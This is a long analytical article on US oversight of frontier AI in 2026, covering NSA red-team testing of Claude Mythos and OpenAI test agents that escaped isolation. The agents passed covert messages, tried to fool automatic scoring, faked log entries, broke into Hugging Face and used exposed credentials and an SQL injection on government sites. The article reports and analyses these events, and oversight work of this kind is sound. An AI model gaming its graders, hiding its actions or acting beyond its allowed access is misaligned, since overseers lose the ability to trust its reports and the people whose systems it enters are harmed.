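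## Claude Mythos: what the NSA learned and what Congress was told

Intelligence agencies tested Claude Mythos on sensitive government systems themselves in 2026, so the government did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of the model. The NSA's director told a senator about the results, and the senator repeated one sentence of what the director said at an open hearing. An unnamed official later gave the press a milder version, and the public cannot tell which is more accurate.

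### A supplier the Pentagon was trying to drop

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were renegotiating a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 27 February President Trump announced that he was shutting the company out of the federal government. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's technology, since the company was one of the few AI companies allowed to operate in classified settings, as Ma (2026) reported. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

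The day before Trump's announcement, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the Pentagon of trying to "bully" Anthropic, which he said had been of "enormous utility" to the intelligence agencies (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic*, 2026).

In April Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. It judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities for a general release. Instead, it gave the model to around 40 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic named only 12 of them, and sources told Axios that the NSA was one of the unnamed organisations. A Pentagon agency was therefore using Anthropic's most powerful model while the Pentagon argued in court that the company's tools threatened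 national security.

Mythos's ability to find software vulnerabilities would explain why the NSA wanted it. By late May, Anthropic said, the model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and Mozilla had patched 271 in a single version of Firefox, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

CISA did not have access to Mythos in April, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026). The White House rejected a plan to admit about 70 more companies to the access programme. Officials doubted that Anthropic had as much computing capacity as its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The programme later grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

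### One sentence at a Banking Committee hearing

On 11 June the Senate Banking Committee held an open hearing on AI and the economy. The committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a technology trade association, the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and the research group AI Now. None was from the NSA or Anthropic. Three days earlier Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had complained to the chairman that key witnesses were missing, including administration officials.

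Warner, who sits on both the Banking and Intelligence Committees, was arguing that developers should have to submit their most advanced models for testing before release. He cited something he had heard in private from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours".

None of the witnesses could confirm or correct this. The committee's Democrats did not mention it in their news release that day, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security* (2026), which covered jobs, chip sales to China and AI companies' debts.

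The Economist quoted Warner on 14 June, and the quotation went viral about a week later, according to Tom's Hardware. Some people who shared it claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, the Economist's defence editor, responded on X that it would be "a mistake to read that literally". According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, he thought Mythos must have worked alongside other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out such caveats.

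According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, Joshi also wrote that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. The official described the work as red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

On 23 June an unnamed official, possibly the same one, told the Associated Press that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

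### Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone do what a system's owner never intended, such as read another user's files. A tester or a model might find one by reading the program's code, or by sending the program unusual input and watching what happens. Exploiting the flaw means turning it into a working attack, which can be much harder. Another security control may block the way to the flaw, or the flaw may only crash the program without giving the intruder control.

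Even a working exploit may give an intruder access to only one machine. To reach a network's secrets, the intruder usually has to gain wider permissions and then move to the machines that hold them. Classified networks are also harder to enter in the first place, because agencies keep them separate from the public internet. A red team can bypass that separation by starting with an account inside the network. This is a sensible test, since a spy or a careless employee could give an attacker the same access, but the result would be weaker evidence of what a hacker abroad could do with Mythos.

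Warner's phrase "broke into" means that systems were successfully exploited, but the official who spoke to the Associated Press said only that vulnerabilities were found. Warner also spoke of almost all classified systems, while the official referred to certain vulnerabilities and did not say how many systems had them.

Both accounts could be true. The official did not deny that Mythos exploited the vulnerabilities later, or that human testers did. Rudd may have told Warner that a red team equipped with Mythos got into almost every system it tried, and Warner could easily have shortened that to say the tool broke into almost all of them. He may also have misheard. The official's version is more cautious but not necessarily more accurate. Warner wanted stricter testing and so had a reason to choose the most alarming version, but officials had a reason to play the result down, since they would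 not want foreign governments to think America's secret networks were easy to enter.

The matter can't be settled unless someone releases details of the test. The most useful details would be which networks the red team attacked, what access it started with, how much people and other tools contributed, and what it counted as a break-in. The agencies have good reason to keep most of this secret, particularly if they haven't yet fixed the vulnerabilities. But Rudd could probably say whether Mythos exploited anything without human help while keeping the network and the flaw secret. The Banking Committee was a poor place to get that answer, because Rudd was not a witness and the committee does not oversee the NSA.

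Warner's remark gave the public a new fact. In April, Axios could not establish how the NSA was using Mythos. After the hearing, an official confirmed that the agencies had tested it on sensitive government systems and found weaknesses. But Warner's account was second-hand, and the witnesses could not usefully challenge it. Other legislators who had heard from Rudd could hardly correct Warner without revealing more of what Rudd had said.

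The same thing could happen after any closed briefing. A member can repeat the alarming conclusion, but the conditions of the test are more likely to be classified. To prevent this, the member could agree on an unclassified sentence with the agency before the hearing. The agency might weaken the sentence, but it would then have to stand by the wording, and reporters would have a more reliable statement to quote.

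### Testing before release under the June order

Warner wanted mandatory testing, but nine days before he spoke, Trump had signed an executive order that made it voluntary (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack, and to set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The order expressly rules out any mandatory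 licence or approval for releasing a model.

Under the text, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Some press accounts incorrectly described the 30 days as a period before public release.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In May Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His AI adviser, David Sacks, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the order to Warner in June and disputed that the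 administration had scaled it back, according to FedScoop. Since Mythos found vulnerabilities within hours, 30 days is probably long enough to learn that a model is dangerous, but repairing the vulnerabilities it finds could take far longer.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that only half of the scheme is voluntary. A developer can refuse to hand over its model but has no way to opt out of the label, which the NSA assigns using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The agencies are to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

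Congress has no stronger claim to the results, because the order does not require anyone to report them to any committee. The NSA's existing duty to inform the intelligence committees still applies, but members of other committees might not even know that a test took place.

The order also gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, although, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, the department's testing centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining CAISI in.

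Ted Budd, a Republican senator, raised this in a letter on 26 June, before other members began asking about it in August. The letter, released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), cited reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings. Budd supported the NSA's role but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and publish what it could. He argued that outside researchers could then build on the results and companies could avoid unsafe products. He gave the example of the security weaknesses CAISI had found in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI was still not publishing in November, so the letter evidently did not change the policy.

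The White House had completed the testing framework by 3 August, according to PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026). That month it told developers that the framework would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the same day the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that he wanted the world to prefer American open-source AI, Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports. The exclusion is a serious gap. Anthropic was able to withdraw Mythos in June, but a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, even if someone discovers a danger.

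### The directive and the shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two new models: Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer limits and was available only to vetted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). Anthropic turned the models off for every customer to make sure it complied. Straight Arrow described the order as the first US use of export controls directly on an AI model instead of on hardware.

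Warner's remark about the classified test spread widely while the models were off, but the test does not appear to have led to the ban. The red teams reportedly got their access through Project Glasswing, which began with Mythos Preview in April, so they had probably tested that older model. IBTimes UK, citing Fortune, traces the order to a finding by Amazon researchers, who had got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted methods of cyberattack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Bessent.

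Anthropic said the problem did not warrant the government's response. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the administration to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good", so the order would deprive defenders of a useful tool while adversaries kept advancing. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of House members demanded the legal justification for the order on 18 June.

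The order was issued on national security grounds, but parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, which interrupted some of the agency's work. Some analysts heard about this roughly a week after the order, according to Defense One's sources. NSA analysts are presumably not foreign nationals, but Anthropic had disabled the model for everyone. It is unclear how much access the agency lost. The official who spoke to Joshi said its red teams no longer had Mythos at all, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. One of Defense One's sources thought the agency might still have access to earlier versions under existing arrangements.

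The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some users in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. MeriTalk reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and cooperate more with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Anthropic began restoring general access on 1 July.

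### "Access to all the models"

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which ones the agency already used, or whether any developer had let it try an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

The NSA might use a model through the developer's own service, run a copy on a government system, or receive a model only to test the security of classified networks. A developer can cut off its own service overnight, as Anthropic did in June, but would find it harder to disable a copy on a government system. The NSA and Cyber Command have a joint task force studying how to run commercial models safely on the most secret networks, according to The Decoder.

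By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, Defense One reported, citing the New York Times. It was testing the defences of American military networks and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A separate national security directive from June instructed intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry and get the best models to their staff without delay. It also encouraged them to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one.

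In September, Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was helping to carry out the June order and was "engaging heavily" with frontier developers. The agency's role may change again once the Super Intelligence Force makes its recommendations.

### User and overseer

The case for giving the NSA early access is strong. Other developers have followed Anthropic with models of similar ability, so defenders may not have long to repair a weakness before attackers can find it too. Someone has to test the models against classified networks, and the NSA has the expertise and the responsibility. Rudd told the Senate Intelligence Committee in written answers (2026) that his job includes serving as National Manager for the government's national security systems. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" to deny intelligence agencies early access, according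 to Machine Brief's *White House's AI Plan*, though he wanted the Commerce Department to have a say too. The Mythos test supports his view even on the milder account, because the agencies learned of weaknesses in their systems from their own testers.

The NSA also decides which models deserve extra scrutiny, which gives it a conflict of interest. An agency that relies on a model may be slow to report a problem if doing so could end its access, and the NSA saw in June how quickly access can end. It also needs the developer's goodwill, because a company that dislikes one assessment can decline to submit its next model early. The NSA's intelligence work creates another conflict, since the agency may want to exploit a flaw abroad before the software's maker repairs it. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the agency had been too lenient with a favoured supplier.

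The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is some evidence against this worry. Defence officials kept calling the company a risk after the NSA began using Mythos, and Commerce later restricted the newer models, so reliance on the technology did not protect Anthropic. But the risk label came from a contract dispute, and the restrictions reportedly began with a complaint from Amazon. Neither episode shows that the NSA would report an unwelcome finding about a model it wanted to keep. The NSA could give up any one model more easily if it bought from several companies, but it would still have an interest in keeping powerful models available.

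A better arrangement would give the NSA early access and let another body judge the models too. CAISI could do this for unclassified tests, as Budd proposed, but the public would gain little unless CAISI could publish again. For tests on classified networks, the intelligence committees are the obvious outside check. They should ask for the red team's written report, since the dispute over what Rudd told Warner shows that a spoken summary can be unreliable.

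## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and the Senate inquiry

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, datasets and code online. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had not told the agents to attack a real company. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the incident on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, so the senators heard from five outside experts, one of whom leads a research group that had studied the agents' logs.

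### The break-in

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. Some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level control of a group of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

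Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Among customer content, they found only five datasets that the agents had opened, all apparently connected to hacking tests. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services.

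The agents did little damage given how deep their access was. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, thought they were mapping out what they could do, not trying to break things. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so an attacker who wanted to cause harm could probably have caused a great deal.

### Who noticed, and when

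Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, cut the agents off and announced the incident on 16 July. It suspected an autonomous agent but did not know whose. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, this was how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

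Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alarm to one of the hacking tests and advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alarm on 5 July revealed that agents had taken over the system that supplies them with software. OpenAI took that system offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered.

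In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It mentioned none of the earlier warnings.

### The FBI and CISA

It is unclear whether the FBI investigated the break-in or CISA helped Hugging Face. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, thought the break-in could be a federal crime. When House members asked OpenAI whether it had told law enforcement or any other agency, the company named none in its reply, according to Casar (2026). OpenAI's July announcement, including its later updates, describes work with Hugging Face, the maker of the vulnerable software, the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, but mentions no contact with an agency about the attack.

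The agencies may still have been involved in the case. Hugging Face, the victim, may have gone to the FBI itself, and investigators often keep quiet about open cases. But the public cannot tell whether the government had the agent logs, or whether it learned about OpenAI's role before everyone else did.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two of the three came from METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models, and the third from Redwood Research. Their 91 pages of findings appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

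*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the work in unusual detail. OpenAI first offered the three investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. It gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and logs from about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to search the logs.

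The return visits gave the investigators much more data. At first they had only about 285 logs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. By the end they estimated that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to get the solutions to their test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so solutions would have been of little use to them. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed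 the main reason for the attack.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the investigators thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had over a hundred. It also cut some details of how it had trained and used the model behind most of the attack, citing intellectual property. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

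Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their report might make other developers reluctant to invite outsiders in, which could mean fewer such investigations. They wrote that this concern had influenced some of their decisions in drafting and redacting, although they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this, but their admission is also a good reason for Congress not to depend on investigators who need the company's permission.

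### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, which is why some critics describe the review as covering a single week. The review left out the agents' first messages to each other in May and the part of their attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, or whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone else. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their review does not verify it.

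Some obstacles were technical. An internal research model ran about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not question it because OpenAI had shut it down. The logs were too long to read in six days, so they used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search and summarise them. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself run the other 5 percent of the attacking agents. The investigators caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had lied to them. At least 7 percent of the logs contained entries that agents had faked. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but more convincing ones would have been harder to spot.

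According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already said that a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar cases. At OpenAI, investigators got logs and interviews but not the main model or the training data.

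A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms rather than the investigators. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If companies would not grant this voluntarily, the reader thought lawmakers should consider requiring it for any incident above a set severity. Such a rule would give investigators a power that the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked.

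### Questions from Congress and the states

Altman met senators privately in late July. On 31 July, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, both members of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked OpenAI for a briefing on how its models had escaped and why the company had taken so long to notice (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*).

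Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went further on 10 August. In a letter released by his office, he and dozens of other members asked for the logs and called for oversight hearings. OpenAI replied on 31 August, largely by pointing to material that was already public. Casar told the company that this was insufficient because it had not said how often its models had accessed the internet without permission, whether monitoring had been off during earlier tests, as the press had reported, or what had happened to the data the agents took. As a member of the minority party, he could do little more than send another letter.

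State officials used compulsory powers sooner. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August through the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They warned it to preserve its records and asked it not to punish whistleblowers, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena demanding, among other things, the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern.

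Two senators wrote to Altman on 9 September. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management. He opened an investigation, asked 16 questions and demanded records by 1 October, CNA reported. He accused OpenAI of redacting important details and called it "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* points out that the evidence for that charge came from OpenAI's own August report. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley also wanted internal communications about the company's decisions and complained that the outside investigators had too little access. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

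Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI seven questions and requested answers by 24 September. Outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the posts by June, so he asked why it had not disclosed them. He also asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information, and requested a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped and done something unauthorised. He argued that the case showed why independent audits should be mandatory, as they would be under his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

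### The hearing of 30 September

The hearing was called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued OpenAI in a California court. The group accused the company of violating the state's computer-access law and sought an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

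Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators his colleagues had found that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of a more ambitious attempt to cheat, and that the agents had spent days trying to hide it. He also warned that agents now work too fast for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI to monitor AI. He wanted developers and the government to publish more about models' capabilities, their safeguards and incidents like this one, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

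Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people. He said models were improving faster than the tools for monitoring them, and recommended independent tests throughout a model's development. He also wanted developers to keep models' written reasoning readable, since investigators depend on it. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. In 2025, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and he knew of no reliable solution.

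Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, looked further ahead, to companies letting AI systems build their successors with less and less human supervision.

Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had directed the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to watch their networks properly, and he asked for a clearer federal point of contact during an attack. The Monterrey case involved a person misusing AI rather than a runaway agent, but a utility would need the same defences against either.

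### Liability and China

Hawley mainly proposed that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause, as manufacturers do for faulty products. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law offers some routes to compensation, including negligence and product liability. Criminal law fits less well because it usually requires proof of a person's intent. Ohm urged the senators to consider strict liability for cases in which an agent injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful.

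Strict liability has a practical advantage here. To prove negligence, a victim has to show what the developer did wrong, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, the victim would mainly have to show that the developer's agent caused the harm. But a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for the same damage, and developers might become more reluctant to admit that an intruder was their own agent.

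It would also depend on victims wanting to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and LASST sued instead. Ohm's version would probably not have covered this incident, since nobody was hurt and a website for developers may not count as critical infrastructure.

Krishnan notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. The day before the hearing, the White House had promoted its new accord with the AI companies as "morally binding". Blumenthal dismissed this at the hearing because a company could stop being morally bound. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also thought voluntary measures were not enough to protect critical infrastructure.

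The senators did not split strictly along party lines over China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried that slowing down would put American companies at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Concern about Chinese competition is some reason not to pause development, but a much weaker reason not to require companies to report break-ins, which would hardly slow their research.

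### What was new

| Statement about OpenAI at the hearing | Speaker | New or already published |
|---|---|---|
| Altman had declined to testify | Hawley | Apparently new |
| OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test | Painter | A new figure: Wijk and colleagues had written "tens of thousands" in August |
| About 1,200 agents used a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | Painter | Published on 26 August |
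| About 700 agents joined the attack | Painter | Published on 26 August |
| The attack grew out of a wider effort to cheat on the test | Painter | Published on 26 August |
| Agents tried to alter logs and disguise how they had done their tasks | Painter | Published on 26 August |
| An OpenAI model reasoned partly in something other than English | Hobbhahn | Researchers had observed it in 2025 |

Nearly everything senators heard about the attack had been public for five weeks. The lower count of agents may only mean that Painter was describing one part of the testing. The hearing was more useful for the witnesses' advice, and it gave senators a chance to question people who understood the evidence. But Painter was not one of the three people who had worked at OpenAI, any of whom could have said more about how the company chose the data and what it was like to negotiate the redactions.

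Senators also had no internal documents from Hawley's request to put to the witnesses, because he held the hearing the day before OpenAI's 1 October deadline to hand over its records.

### After the deadline

The hearing ended without agreement on next steps. By mid-November there was no public sign that OpenAI had answered Hawley's questions or that the Senate had issued a subpoena. OpenAI may have replied privately, since companies often send documents to committee staff without announcing it. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Hawley will lose his chair. Kim and Blumenthal share many of his concerns, so the inquiry could continue, but a new chair will have to decide whether to pursue his questions.

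California got further when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October as part of an investigation he had opened in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Later that month, the Federal Trade Commission also subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and eight other state attorneys general sued it under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

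Bonta also sued on 16 November. His complaint says OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. Bonta's investigators obtained at least a number, after Casar had asked in August how often OpenAI's models had acted outside their limits and Blumenthal had asked in September for a full list.

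But OpenAI did not answer their detailed questions about the 80 incidents, according to California's complaint, as reported in the Russian-language article *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI из-за атаки ИИ-агентов на Hugging Face* (2026). The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

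Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices. He is seeking a court order and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Pusateri has a point, as Anthropic and Meta had also reported break-ins by their agents, but that does not explain why OpenAI had disclosed so few of its own incidents.

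### Summoning the company

OpenAI's absence mattered most to the senators on subjects that the outside investigators had agreed not to examine. Painter could explain what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but he was unlikely to know who decided to restart the tests on 7 July, whether anyone had called the FBI, or when the company's safety committee first heard about the escapes. No witness could promise that OpenAI would do anything differently, whereas Brad Smith made several commitments on Microsoft's behalf in 2024 and members could ask him for dates.

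There is also a case for hearing only from the experts. A chief executive gets asked about everything his company does, and Altman would have faced more of these questions than most. With LASST in court and at least one state subpoena outstanding, his lawyers would probably have told him to stay close to the published report. The experts could speak more freely and compare several companies, although METR still had reason to be careful because it needs good relations with developers to get access.

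A committee could get the documents first, have its staff go through them with people like the METR and Redwood investigators, and then question the company. Altman could describe the company's future plans, but the best witness from OpenAI might be someone who dealt with the alarms in June and July and could tell the senators why the tests continued.

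## OpenAI's agents on US government websites

On 25 September 2026, five days before the Senate hearing on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The agents were looking up public information during training and evaluation, and nobody has found that they reached anything secret. But one agent had used login details it found online, and another, probably also OpenAI's, had tried to hack an Education Department site. This time federal agencies ran the affected websites, so they could check their own server records.

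OpenAI had by then notified dozens of organisations, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The company generally withheld their names and let them decide whether to go public.

### Three federal websites

The mildest case involved the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Agents visited SEC.gov and Investor.gov, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Metz, Stone and Bleiberg's *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*. They copied public information and posted some of it on an online forum. OpenAI said they had not used SEC credentials, entered any accounts or changed anything. The SEC said it was in contact with the company and knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried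 out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

At the Census Bureau, an agent found login details exposed online and retrieved data with them. OpenAI conceded that the agent should not have used the login details, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*, which relays a Washington Post report. The Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, said the data were public and included nothing private. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes the login details as developer credentials. If these were the free keys that the bureau issues to programmers who register, the agent gained little that it could not have had by requesting a key.

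The Education Department case is the only one of the three that involved an attempted hack. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that on 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the department's Civil Rights Data Collection, a public database of school statistics. One request was a basic SQL injection, an attempt to slip a database command into an ordinary search. The site expects a number that stands for a state, but an agent sent 1 followed by "OR 1=1". That condition is always true, so it can make a badly built site return every record instead of one state's. In the previous 40 seconds, the site had received other odd values, including 0, -1 and 999, which might have been a harmless way to learn how it numbers the states.

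The injection failed. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* reports that the department said its reviews had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". OpenAI confirmed the Census and SEC incidents but was still investigating this one.

### How outsiders found the traces

Cable and his co-authors were working with Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave. They had no access to OpenAI's logs or the department's, but they could see the requests because the agents had sent them through other people's websites, apparently to get around limits on the agents' internet access.

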